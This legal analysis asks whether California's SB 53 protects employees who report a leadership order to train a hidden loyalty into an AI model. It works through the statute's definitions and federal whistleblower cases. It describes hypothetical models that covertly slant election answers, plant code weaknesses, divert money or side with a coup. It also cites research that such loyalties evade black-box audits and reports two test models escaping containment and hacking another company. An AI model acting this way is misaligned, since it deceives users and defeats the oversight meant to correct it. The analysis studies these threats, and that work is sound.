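# Does California's SB 53 protect reports of a leadership order to give an AI model a hidden loyalty?

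## What the order is and what SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. One part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act ("the Act"), requires developers of these models to publish information about them and to report certain accidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Another part, a chapter in California's Labor Code, forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a danger or a breach of the Act.

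The legislature named malicious use and malfunction as concerns in its findings, giving hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. An employee at an AI company might instead come across an order from the company's leaders to build a model that secretly works for them. Whether the Labor Code chapter protects an employee who reports that order depends on a few definitions, most of which the legislature seems to have written with other cases in mind.

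### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately trains into a model to advance one person's or group's interests, without telling users, auditors or other affected people. That person or group is the beneficiary (researchers say "principal"). Developers train models by showing them examples and rewarding some responses over others, and the methods that make a model polite can also make it favour a particular person. If a company announces that its chatbot will recommend the company's own products, the chatbot is biased but has no hidden loyalty. A bias towards its maker that a model picks up by accident is not a hidden loyalty either, because nobody intended it.

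*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists an executive at an AI company among the possible beneficiaries of a secret loyalty, along with hostile states. Company leaders have an advantage over most others who might want such a model. A foreign government would have to break into the company's systems or recruit someone inside, but a chief executive already has authority over the people who run the training, and usually over those who test the finished model, monitor it in use and write the company's public documents about it. The chief executive can give the instruction through the ordinary chain of command, perhaps in pieces that look harmless to the staff who carry them out.

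Outsiders may well miss a hidden loyalty. According to the same paper, developers can already train small-scale versions of such loyalties into openly available models, and "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, do not detect them. So the employees who receive the order, or who notice its traces in the training data, may be the only people able to report it.

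Five invented orders serve as test cases throughout:

- *Political slant.* The chief executive has staff train a public chatbot to favour the executive's preferred candidates when users ask about an election. The chatbot presents its answers as neutral.
- *Commercial bias.* The chief executive has a general-purpose assistant steer users towards the company's own products. Users take the recommendations for impartial advice.
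- *Code sabotage.* A coding agent (a model that writes and edits software largely on its own) plants security weaknesses in the systems of customers whom the chief executive has chosen. For everyone else it writes sound code.
- *Theft.* An agent with access to payment systems diverts money to accounts that the chief executive controls. It records the transfers as routine business.
- *Help in seizing power.* A model inside government or military systems works normally for as long as nobody challenges the constitutional order. If the chief executive joins an attempt to seize power, the model takes the executive's side.

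### What an employee may report

The main provision of the whistleblower chapter is section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code. It protects a "covered employee" (roughly, someone whose job includes managing the risk of serious AI accidents) who discloses either of two kinds of information. The danger category is information that what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", provided that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The breach category is information that the developer has violated the Act. In both cases the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the danger or the breach, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected.

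To be protected, the employee must report to one of the recipients the section names: the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and the general public are not on the list. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the most detailed legal analysis of this chapter, lists among the chapter's limits that it does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

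Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, open to covered employees who believe in good faith that they have information on either subject. Officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, but if an employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer need not share that report with the person accused. The legislature evidently foresaw complaints about company leaders, though not necessarily complaints about an order to give a model a hidden loyalty.

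If an employee's report falls in either category and the employee shows that it contributed to, say, a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can also order temporary relief while the case runs and award attorney's fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, so the employee's own lawsuit probably deters a company more than the fine does.

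SB 53 leaves intact an older and broader statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in any industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. Theft is a crime, so an employee who reports an order to steal can rely on section 1102.5 regardless of what SB 53 covers. SB 53's danger category matters most when the order breaks no other law, or none that the employee can identify.

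The breach category covers only breaches of duties in the Act, and those duties depend on the size of the company. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

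| Duty under the Act | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how the company manages catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers |
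| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers |

A statement does not count as false or misleading under these rules if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaching the main duties, for up to $1 million per violation.

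No provision in the table forbids a company from training a hidden loyalty into a model. The Act is mostly about disclosure, and such an order can breach it only indirectly, for instance by contradicting something the company's framework promises.

### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

The danger category depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines twice, once for the Act and once for the Labor Code. Laid out as a set of conditions, the Labor Code version runs roughly like this:

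```
a foreseeable and material risk
  that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model
  will materially contribute to
    (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured)
    or (more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost)
  in a single incident where the model is
    (giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction)
    or (committing a cyberattack or a listed crime without human oversight)
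    or (evading the control of its developer or user)
and no exclusion applies
```

Every condition has to hold at once. A terrible outcome that misses one of them is not a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense.

SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material", which sets how probable the harm must be, but it defines neither word and gives no percentage. The standard looks fairly easy to meet. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares it with New York's RAISE Act as proposed, which would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. SB 53 has neither requirement. The developer's activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so there can be other causes. Because the definition concerns a risk, the harm need not have happened yet.

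The harm threshold is much harder to meet. It requires more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The Act defines property as "tangible or intangible", which would include money and data. The Labor Code chapter doesn't define property, but a court would probably borrow the Act's definition. Under both the Act and the chapter, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count toward the $1 billion. Harm to an election or to constitutional government counts only if it comes with casualties or property loss on this scale.

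All of the harm must also arise "from a single incident". LawAI gives the example of a model that might cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. Those deaths might not count as one incident, so the risk of them might not be reportable. This matters because many hidden loyalties would work through small nudges across millions of conversations.

The model itself must then be doing one of three things. The weapons clause covers expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The unsupervised-crime clause covers cyberattacks, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, when the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Theft here includes theft by false pretense, which means getting property by lying. The evasion clause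 covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Only the unsupervised-crime clause requires a lack of human oversight, so a model that gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent falls under the weapons clause even if a person supervises every step.

Three exclusions follow:

- Information that the model outputs, if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. This mainly trims the weapons clause.
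- Lawful activity of the federal government. The word "lawful" does a lot of work here for a model in military systems, because an attempt to seize power would presumably not qualify.
- Harm from a model in combination with other software, where the model did not materially contribute. Since the main definition already requires a material contribution, this exclusion seems to add little.

Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes, which helps an employee in a doubtful case. But the law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and such a contract might well exist if the model runs in government systems.

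### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 has a second defined term, "critical safety incident", which is easy to confuse with catastrophic risk. In the Act it means any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour), modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
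3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test that sets out to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception incident can occur before anyone is harmed. It also sounds most like a hidden loyalty, but it requires deception against the developer, and here a leader of the developer asked for the hidden loyalty.

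SB 53 does not include critical safety incidents among its protected subjects, and LawAI points out that it does not protect an employee who merely warns that one might happen. However, frontier developers must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A company that fails to make these reports violates the Act, and a covered employee can report that violation under the breach category. The Act also uses the term to define a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

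California officials have already applied the definition once in public. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That position fits the text, because a break-in that injures nobody can qualify only if it causes catastrophic-scale property loss or involves the deception incident, which requires its own link to catastrophic risk. The decision concerned a company's duty to report and does not directly settle anything about employees, but it suggests that officials take the thresholds seriously even when a model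 has plainly done something alarming.

The Labor Code chapter repeats both definitions with small changes. Where the Act uses "frontier model", the chapter uses "foundation model", a wider term for any model with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses, regardless of computing power. The danger category can therefore still apply if a frontier developer hides a loyalty in one of its smaller models. The duty to report incidents would not apply, because it covers only frontier models. The Act encourages but does not require reports about smaller ones.

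The other difference is in the first incident on the list. Under the Labor Code, tampering with a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to "damage to, or loss of, property", with no minimum sum. Under the Act, it counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. If an outsider alters a model's weights and the model then causes a customer to lose $10,000, that is a critical safety incident when deciding which employees are protected, but not when deciding what the company must report. The Labor Code's definition therefore protects more employees than the Act's would. LawAI notes that, on a broad reading, the protected group could include anyone with some responsibility for information security.

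### Which companies the law covers

The Act creates no public register of frontier developers, and companies usually keep their computing totals secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts estimated only a few models were above the Act's computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to cross it soon. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, with OpenAI as the only large one.

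That list is now out of date, and it may have been too short when it appeared. Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, in a post that included the phrase "frontier AI developers like ourselves". OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and identifies it in the text as its frontier AI framework under the Act. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A published framework is good evidence that a company expects the law to apply to it, though some companies may have been responding mainly to European rules.

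Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies are covered and also names Microsoft. The estimate deserves some caution because, according to the same article, no current model meets the computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with any company being covered. OpenAI and Anthropic are the safest examples of covered companies, since both have publicly treated the Act as binding on them. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are likely covered too.

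What SB 53 covers may change. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is putting the law into practice, still listed which companies such rules should cover as one of the state's open design choices on 10 November.

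### Amendments and court rulings

The text above still appears to be the law in early December 2026. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to extend the Act to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The request came in the last days of the legislative session. The Next Web reported doubts that the changes could pass in time, and there is no sign that they did. In October, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) listed two new laws on independent AI audits, AB 1405 and SB 813, among the session's most discussed bills. Neither law changes what an employee may report under section 1107.1, though audits might one day make hidden loyalties easier to find.

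No court ruling on the whistleblower chapter has come to light either. In the nearest litigation, xAI has challenged a different statute, California's law on disclosing training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* covers the state's defence of that law in the federal appeals court. There are no official figures on whistleblower reports yet. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of covered employees' reports.

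## The case that the order is a reportable catastrophic risk

No court has ruled on this question, so a lawyer for an employee who reported such an order would have to argue from the text of SB 53. The most helpful word is probably "risk", because it means a company can't defeat the claim just by showing that the hidden loyalty has done nothing yet.

The definition of catastrophic risk also covers unreleased models. It lists a developer's development, storage, use and deployment of a model, and under the Act a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. The other three words would be redundant if only deployed models could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature evidently had unreleased models in mind, because it also required large developers to plan for catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight. An employee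 who finds a hidden loyalty in the training data could therefore report it months before release.

An order that nobody has acted on is harder to treat as a reportable risk, because the danger has to come from the developer's "activities". A company could argue that an instruction its staff refused never became an activity. The employee could reply that deciding what a model should do is part of developing it. That reply is much stronger once someone has started to assemble training data.

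### The legislature's purposes

Courts must construe SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which helps the employee only if those purposes extend to a case like this. Several of the sixteen findings that open the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) help the employee's case. The finding on malicious use and loss of control doesn't specify who the malicious user must be. A chief executive who has a model plant weaknesses in customers' software is using it maliciously, just as a thief who stole the model and did the same would be. Another finding describes whistleblower protections as a key instrument of transparency. Under the last finding, collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, and it's hard to see how secretly training a model to serve the boss could count as due care.

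There is also a hint that the legislature thought about insiders. A large developer's framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes by "internal or external parties". (Whether a change that the chief executive ordered is unauthorized is a separate question.)

A company could cite the same findings to argue for a narrower reading. They call for "targeted interventions", express concern about burdening smaller companies, and leave risks from models behind the frontier to possible future legislation. This suggests that the legislature wanted to limit the law's reach. Liberal construction lets a court choose the wider of two fair meanings of an unclear word, but it doesn't let a court delete a condition, so the harm must still come from one of the kinds of conduct that the definition lists. The liberal construction clause will matter most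 for words that SB 53 leaves undefined, such as "foreseeable", "material" and "specific".

Two of the findings refer to a working group that Governor Newsom convened, and one cites the group's report as background to the law. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), Newsom requested this panel of academics and policy experts in September 2024. Its final report came out on 17 June 2025, about three months before he signed SB 53.

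In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed that many existing whistleblower laws focus on violations of law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be taking a clear risk without breaking any law. They therefore suggested that policymakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps drawing on the idea of "good faith" reporting in cybersecurity. They also argued that AI policy should rest on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as on observed harms. This second argument helps an employee who reports a hidden loyalty, because the employee will rarely have a past accident to cite.

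The working group's phrase "may consider" is mild, and the group declined to argue for or against any particular bill. In *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative welcomed the passage as a call to protect reports that go beyond strict legal violations, which is stronger than what the group wrote. The legislature then took only part of the advice. It protected reports of danger where the company has broken no law, but only if they came from covered employees and concerned dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk.

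SB 53 also uses "reasonable cause to believe" rather than good faith as the test for protection against retaliation. As LawAI points out, an employee who uses a large developer's anonymous internal channel in good faith but without reasonable cause has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1(a) if the company identifies them.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, sent the group comments on its draft in April. They thought the draft might suggest protecting reports of lawful but dangerous conduct only if the conduct broke company policy, and that this would discourage companies from adopting strict policies. They proposed following the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois has a similar law for private employees. At the time, according to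 Bullock and Arnold, the SB 53 bill protected disclosures about "critical risks". The final law protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which is the federal phrase with two adjectives swapped. This doesn't prove that the legislature borrowed from federal law, but a California court would very likely want to know how federal judges have read the federal phrase.

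### The researchers' threat model

The employee would also need grounds for thinking the danger is real. Several researchers have argued that it is, and that company leaders are among the people to worry about most. They discuss what a hidden loyalty could do to the world and how to prevent it, but they don't address whether an employee's report about one would meet a definition in SB 53.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policy, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems replace those people, that check disappears. Leaders could make the systems openly obedient to themselves, hide a loyalty in them, or keep the most powerful capabilities for their own use.

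Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the greatest source of hidden loyalties. In its main scenario, a chief executive first replaces much of the company's staff with obedient AI systems, then orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models do the same for their successors, some of which eventually control military equipment. The loyal systems might need to control only a fraction of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

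If the scenario reached that stage, there might be nobody left to blow the whistle, because no human except the chief executive would need to know. SB 53 can only help earlier, while people still prepare the training data and check the results.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) likewise treats company leadership and states as the greatest concern. It forecasts that secret loyalties will become a serious risk "probably within a few years".

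Real models provide some evidence too. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a 2026 summary of the same paper, identifies them as xAI's Grok 4 and Elon Musk, who runs xAI. The company called the behaviour unintended. If so, it wasn't a hidden loyalty in the sense used here, but it does show that a widely used model can defer to its maker's leader without users knowing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that outside audits of small research models mostly missed narrow hidden loyalties even when the auditors knew the beneficiary, although knowing this improved their results.

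All this helps the employee show that the harm is foreseeable, since specialists have described it in print, but it helps much less in showing that the harm is likely. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that all three of its risk factors depended on AI far more advanced than the systems of the time, and that hidden loyalties also depended on governments and militaries using AI in key positions. A company's lawyers would quote that.

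*A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support military targeting. But it leaves open whether anyone can yet build a broader kind of loyalty, in which the model decides for itself when to act or what to do. An employee who reports an order to build one may face the objection that the company couldn't have carried it out.

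### "Foreseeable", "material", "specific and substantial"

The danger category requires both a foreseeable and material catastrophic risk and a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from that risk. A report can meet one requirement and not the other.

In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated that general kind of harm, even without predicting exactly how it would happen. Foreseeability should be the easiest part for the employee to show, because a chief executive who orders a hidden loyalty wants the model to act on it when the occasion arises, whereas an accidental flaw may cause harm that nobody expected.

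The risk must be "material", which roughly means large enough to affect a sensible person's decisions. The developer's activities must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which means contribute more than trivially. A one per cent chance of several hundred deaths is presumably a material risk and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster presumably isn't, although a court might weigh the size of the harm along with its probability.

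The word "substantial" adds little, at least for threats to life, because a danger of killing as many people as a catastrophic risk requires is substantial on any view. The employee could have more trouble showing that the danger is "specific." They might have excellent evidence that a model is loyal to the chief executive, and good reason to think such a model could one day do terrible damage, but be unable to say whom it would harm, how or when.

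The phrase "public health or safety" may not cover every catastrophic risk, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes pure property loss. An order to steal several billion dollars might meet that definition while endangering nobody's health or physical safety. On the broad reading, the legislature must have regarded losses on that scale as a matter of public safety, since it included them in the definition. A company could answer that the property figure has other uses in the Labor Code chapter, such as defining the critical safety incidents that determine who is a covered employee. The company's reading seems to fit the grammar slightly better, but the employee's seems to fit the statute's purpose better. Protection for reports of orders involving theft or commercial bias could depend heavily on which reading a court prefers.

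The "reasonable cause to believe" standard applies to all of this, and it doesn't require the employee to be right. LawAI considers the standard friendly to whistleblowers but worries that "catastrophic risk" is so hard to calculate that people will be put off reporting anyway. That worry seems well founded here, because an engineer who finds suspicious training data has no obvious way to estimate how many deaths it could lead to.

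### A loyalty that lies dormant

A hidden loyalty would probably have no effect for most of the time it exists. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that the best strategy for such a model will be to behave well for a long time, until it has enough leverage to act. This is the hardest fact for the broad reading to accommodate, because it is unclear whether a danger that may not appear for years, and may never appear, is specific and substantial today.

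Federal courts have faced a version of this question under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. The leading decision is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police. In late 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staffer that her force was short of money and officers, and described what that meant for public safety. The Interior Department removed her in 2004. The board that hears federal employees' appeals treated her statements as a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ. The Federal Circuit held that this was the wrong test, because someone who disagrees with a policy may also be disclosing a danger it creates.

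The judges then set out how to recognize a substantial and specific danger:

- *Likelihood.* The law should not protect a disclosure if harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions".
- *Timing.* Harm in the immediate or near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- *Nature of the harm.* The worse the potential consequences, the more substantial the danger.

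According to the Federal Circuit, likelihood and timing affect whether a danger is specific, while the nature of the harm affects whether it is substantial. A danger has to be both, so an employee who reports a hidden loyalty can't necessarily make up for a vague or remote danger by pointing out how terrible the harm would be.

The court also repeated two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment is not protected, but a nuclear engineer who warns that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected.

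The reactor example gives the employee some support, because a bad cooling system is also a dormant danger. The reactor can run for years before anything goes wrong, but the engineer can still name the machine, the defect and what will happen if the cooling fails. So dormancy alone shouldn't rule out protection.

The case returned to the Federal Circuit as *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), and the court applied the factors to what Chambers had told the newspaper. She had said that traffic accidents were up on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this statement because she had named a harm that had already happened and given its cause. The law did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more, because it revealed no danger in itself.

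The Federal Circuit reviewed earlier cases and found that employees had succeeded with specific evidence of past harm or of detailed circumstances that made harm likely. One employee, who designed body armour, warned that real mines were far more powerful than the ones he had to design against. His disclosure counted because soldiers who relied on the armour would be in grave danger, and he didn't have to show that anyone had already died.

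The most difficult precedent for treating a dormant loyalty as a reportable risk is the Federal Circuit's *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017). Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Department of Energy, objected to his supervisor's plan to stop funding a satellite instrument that detects nuclear explosions in space. He argued that losing it would endanger the public. The consequences of missing a nuclear explosion could be grave, but the board found that he had alleged neither a quantifiable harm nor a likelihood of harm, only something that might happen at an undefined point in the future, and the Federal Circuit saw no error in that finding.

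A company would compare a dormant loyalty with Standley's missing instrument, but there are good replies. Standley represented himself and did not appeal the board's findings about the danger, and the decision is nonprecedential, so it doesn't bind even later panels of the same court. More importantly, Standley was objecting to a budget choice that officials had the discretion to make, and nobody was planning a nuclear explosion. Someone who orders a hidden loyalty is deliberately preparing a model to act, and that intention is evidence about how likely the harm is.

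These decisions don't bind a court interpreting SB 53, because they concern a federal statute for federal employees and California's courts have the last word on California law. They are useful guidance because the phrases are nearly identical and because Bommasani and colleagues based their discussion of whistleblower protection on the federal act. But a California court has reasons to be more generous to whistleblowers. SB 53, unlike the federal act, attaches a definition of catastrophic risk to the phrase, and it calls for liberal construction. The legislature was also trying to prevent rare disasters. If a court required a catastrophe to be both probable and imminent, hardly any report about advanced AI would qualify.

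The counterargument is that "specific and substantial danger" must add something to "catastrophic risk", most obviously specificity, or the legislature could have simply protected reports of catastrophic risk. A court could accept both points by relaxing the federal approach to timing while still requiring the employee to identify a particular danger. That would probably be the fairest reading, though the text doesn't require it.

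The federal test for a reasonable belief would also help the employee. Under the Federal Circuit's 2010 wording, a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer, knowing what the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably conclude that the disclosure showed the danger. The court counted Chambers's expertise in public safety in her favour. Covered employees work on the risk of serious AI incidents, so a court could give their judgment similar weight. But it might expect them to check facts they could easily find, such as where the company has deployed the model.

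### An order with a target, and an order to be loyal

The federal factors give very different results depending on how much the order contains. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* makes a relevant distinction between loyal models that would take a narrow action fixed in advance and those that would use their own judgment about what best serves the beneficiary.

Suppose the chief executive's code sabotage order names both the customer and the action. When the coding agent works for a particular electricity company, it must leave a weakness in the software that controls the power network, and nobody may use the weakness until the executive asks. An employee finds the instruction and the matching training data.

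This looks a lot like the defective cooling system. The employee can name the place, the defect and the people who would suffer, and can explain how a blackout would follow. The executive may leave the loyalty dormant for years, but the weakness exists as soon as the agent writes it into the software. An outside attacker might find it first, so the harm doesn't depend on the executive's decision. Even a court that followed the federal cases closely could find this danger specific. The employee would need grounds for thinking the damage could reach the statutory threshold, which is easier to argue for a power network than for a chain of clothes shops.

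If the chief executive says only that the model should always put the executive's interests first and never reveal that it does so, the order specifies no target, action or date. A company would compare the employee's report to the complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency isn't doing enough, which may raise a serious concern but doesn't describe a specific danger.

The employee could reply that the order identifies a particular model and beneficiary, and that a model free to choose its own methods has more ways to cause harm than one with a fixed task. This makes sense as an argument about safety, but it does little to show that the harm is specific. The more ways the harm could happen, the less the employee can say about any one of them, whereas Standley could at least name the capability that the country would lose.

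Evidence about deployment would help the employee most. If the same model is about to run a hospital's drug-dispensing system or guide military drones, the employee can explain what loyalty to the executive could mean there, and the report begins to resemble the engineer's. Without such facts, an order to make the model loyal probably falls outside the danger category, even on a fairly generous reading. This is perverse from a safety point of view. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats broad loyalties, in which the model chooses when to act or what to do, as the most concerning kind, and an employee would find those the hardest to describe as a specific danger.

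The order to help in seizing power falls somewhere in between. It identifies the institutions where the model runs, the side the model is to take and the event that will trigger it, but not whether that event will ever happen. That depends largely on the person who gave the order, whereas in Standley's case it depended on someone setting off a nuclear weapon, which neither he nor his supervisor could control or predict. Messages about a planned takeover, or secret approaches to military commanders, would make the danger much more specific. If the employee has only the order, the company can call the coup speculative, and the employee has to persuade the court that nobody orders a hidden loyalty without at least considering using it.

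## The case that the order falls outside catastrophic risk

A company's best argument is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct, and that having a hidden loyalty isn't one of them. The company could win on this argument while accepting almost everything in the broad reading, including that SB 53 protects reports about unreleased models and dormant dangers. It could even agree that secretly loyal AI is a serious threat.

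### A closed list

The definition requires an incident involving a model "doing any of the following", then lists clauses on weapons, unsupervised crime and evasion of control. Nothing in the wording suggests that these are only examples. A legislature that wants an open list usually writes "such as" or ends with a catch-all for similar conduct. The drafters did broaden one category explicitly, since the unsupervised-crime clause covers theft "including theft by false pretense". This supports the inference lawyers call *expressio unius*, that a legislature that names some things means to leave out the rest. Courts can set the inference aside if it would defeat a law's evident purpose, but it is hard to reject when the list is this short and technical.

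A hidden loyalty is by definition kept secret, but the list covers lying to people only as theft by false pretense, which requires that the lie be used to obtain property. A chatbot that presents slanted election answers as neutral may deceive millions of people without taking anything from them. SB 53 addresses deception as such in one other place, the deception incident, which covers only deception against the developer. A company would argue that the legislature considered deceptive models and chose not to include those that deceive their users.

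Bias and the concentration of power aren't on the list either. If an executive used loyal models to take over a government, the definition would count only whatever killings, thefts or cyberattacks the models carried out along the way, and only if the other conditions were met, even though most people would call the takeover itself a catastrophe.

The items on the list are also things a model does, whereas a loyalty is a disposition. An employee who can show only that a model is loyal to the chief executive therefore also needs some reason to think the loyalty would lead the model to do something on the list. This is a strong objection to a report of an order that asks only for loyalty. It is much weaker against a report of an order to make the model sabotage code or commit theft, because that order itself describes something close to listed conduct.

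### What staff told the legislators

California courts often consult committee analyses when a law's wording is unclear. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote one on SB 53 for a hearing on 11 September 2025, when the definitions were nearly final.

The staff warned that large parts of the population could become "highly susceptible to the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors", and that manipulation on that scale could undermine democratic institutions. They quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on the danger that people who control powerful systems will use them to suppress dissent and spread propaganda. They also mentioned bias as a kind of malfunction. The staff therefore gave committee members a fair description of the political slant order and part of the motive for an order to help in seizing power, but the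 bill the members were considering listed neither. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the narrow reading.

The staff also explained the choice of the three kinds of conduct. Newsom's working group had advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technology such as search engines. According to the staff, each item on the list would once have required expert knowledge. A search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can guide them through making one. A company would add that newspapers and broadcasters favoured their owners' candidates long before chatbots. The comparison is imperfect because people can read everything a newspaper prints but can't see what a chatbot tells others. Still, the comparison offers a principled reason for leaving bias off the list.

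One sentence in the analysis supports the opposite view. The staff wrote that because frontier models can work with little or no human prompting, they could "commit crimes, deceive users, or evade control" in new ways. This suggests the staff thought the list already covered deceiving users. But they more likely had theft by false pretense in mind, and a court is unlikely to add a fourth kind of conduct because of two words in a staff analysis.

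### Defenders and critics of a narrow law

The bill's political history also helps the company. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which the committee's staff called "much narrower than its predecessor". Even under the liberal construction clause, a company can argue that the legislature's purposes included passing a modest law that the governor would sign.

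The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted the bill to be more modest still, and opposed it without amendments. They argued that existing whistleblower law was enough because it protects reports of illegal acts, which is a clear standard, and they complained that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was subjective. An employee could quote that complaint to show that even opponents thought the phrase left room for interpretation, but it doesn't help with the list of conduct. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047.

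*Trust but Verify*, the study of how California is implementing the law, offers a more general defence. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, so on this view a short list of dangers is tolerable as a first step. But that purpose also supports the employee's case, because whistleblowers are one of the few ways the state could learn of a danger that nobody had thought to list.

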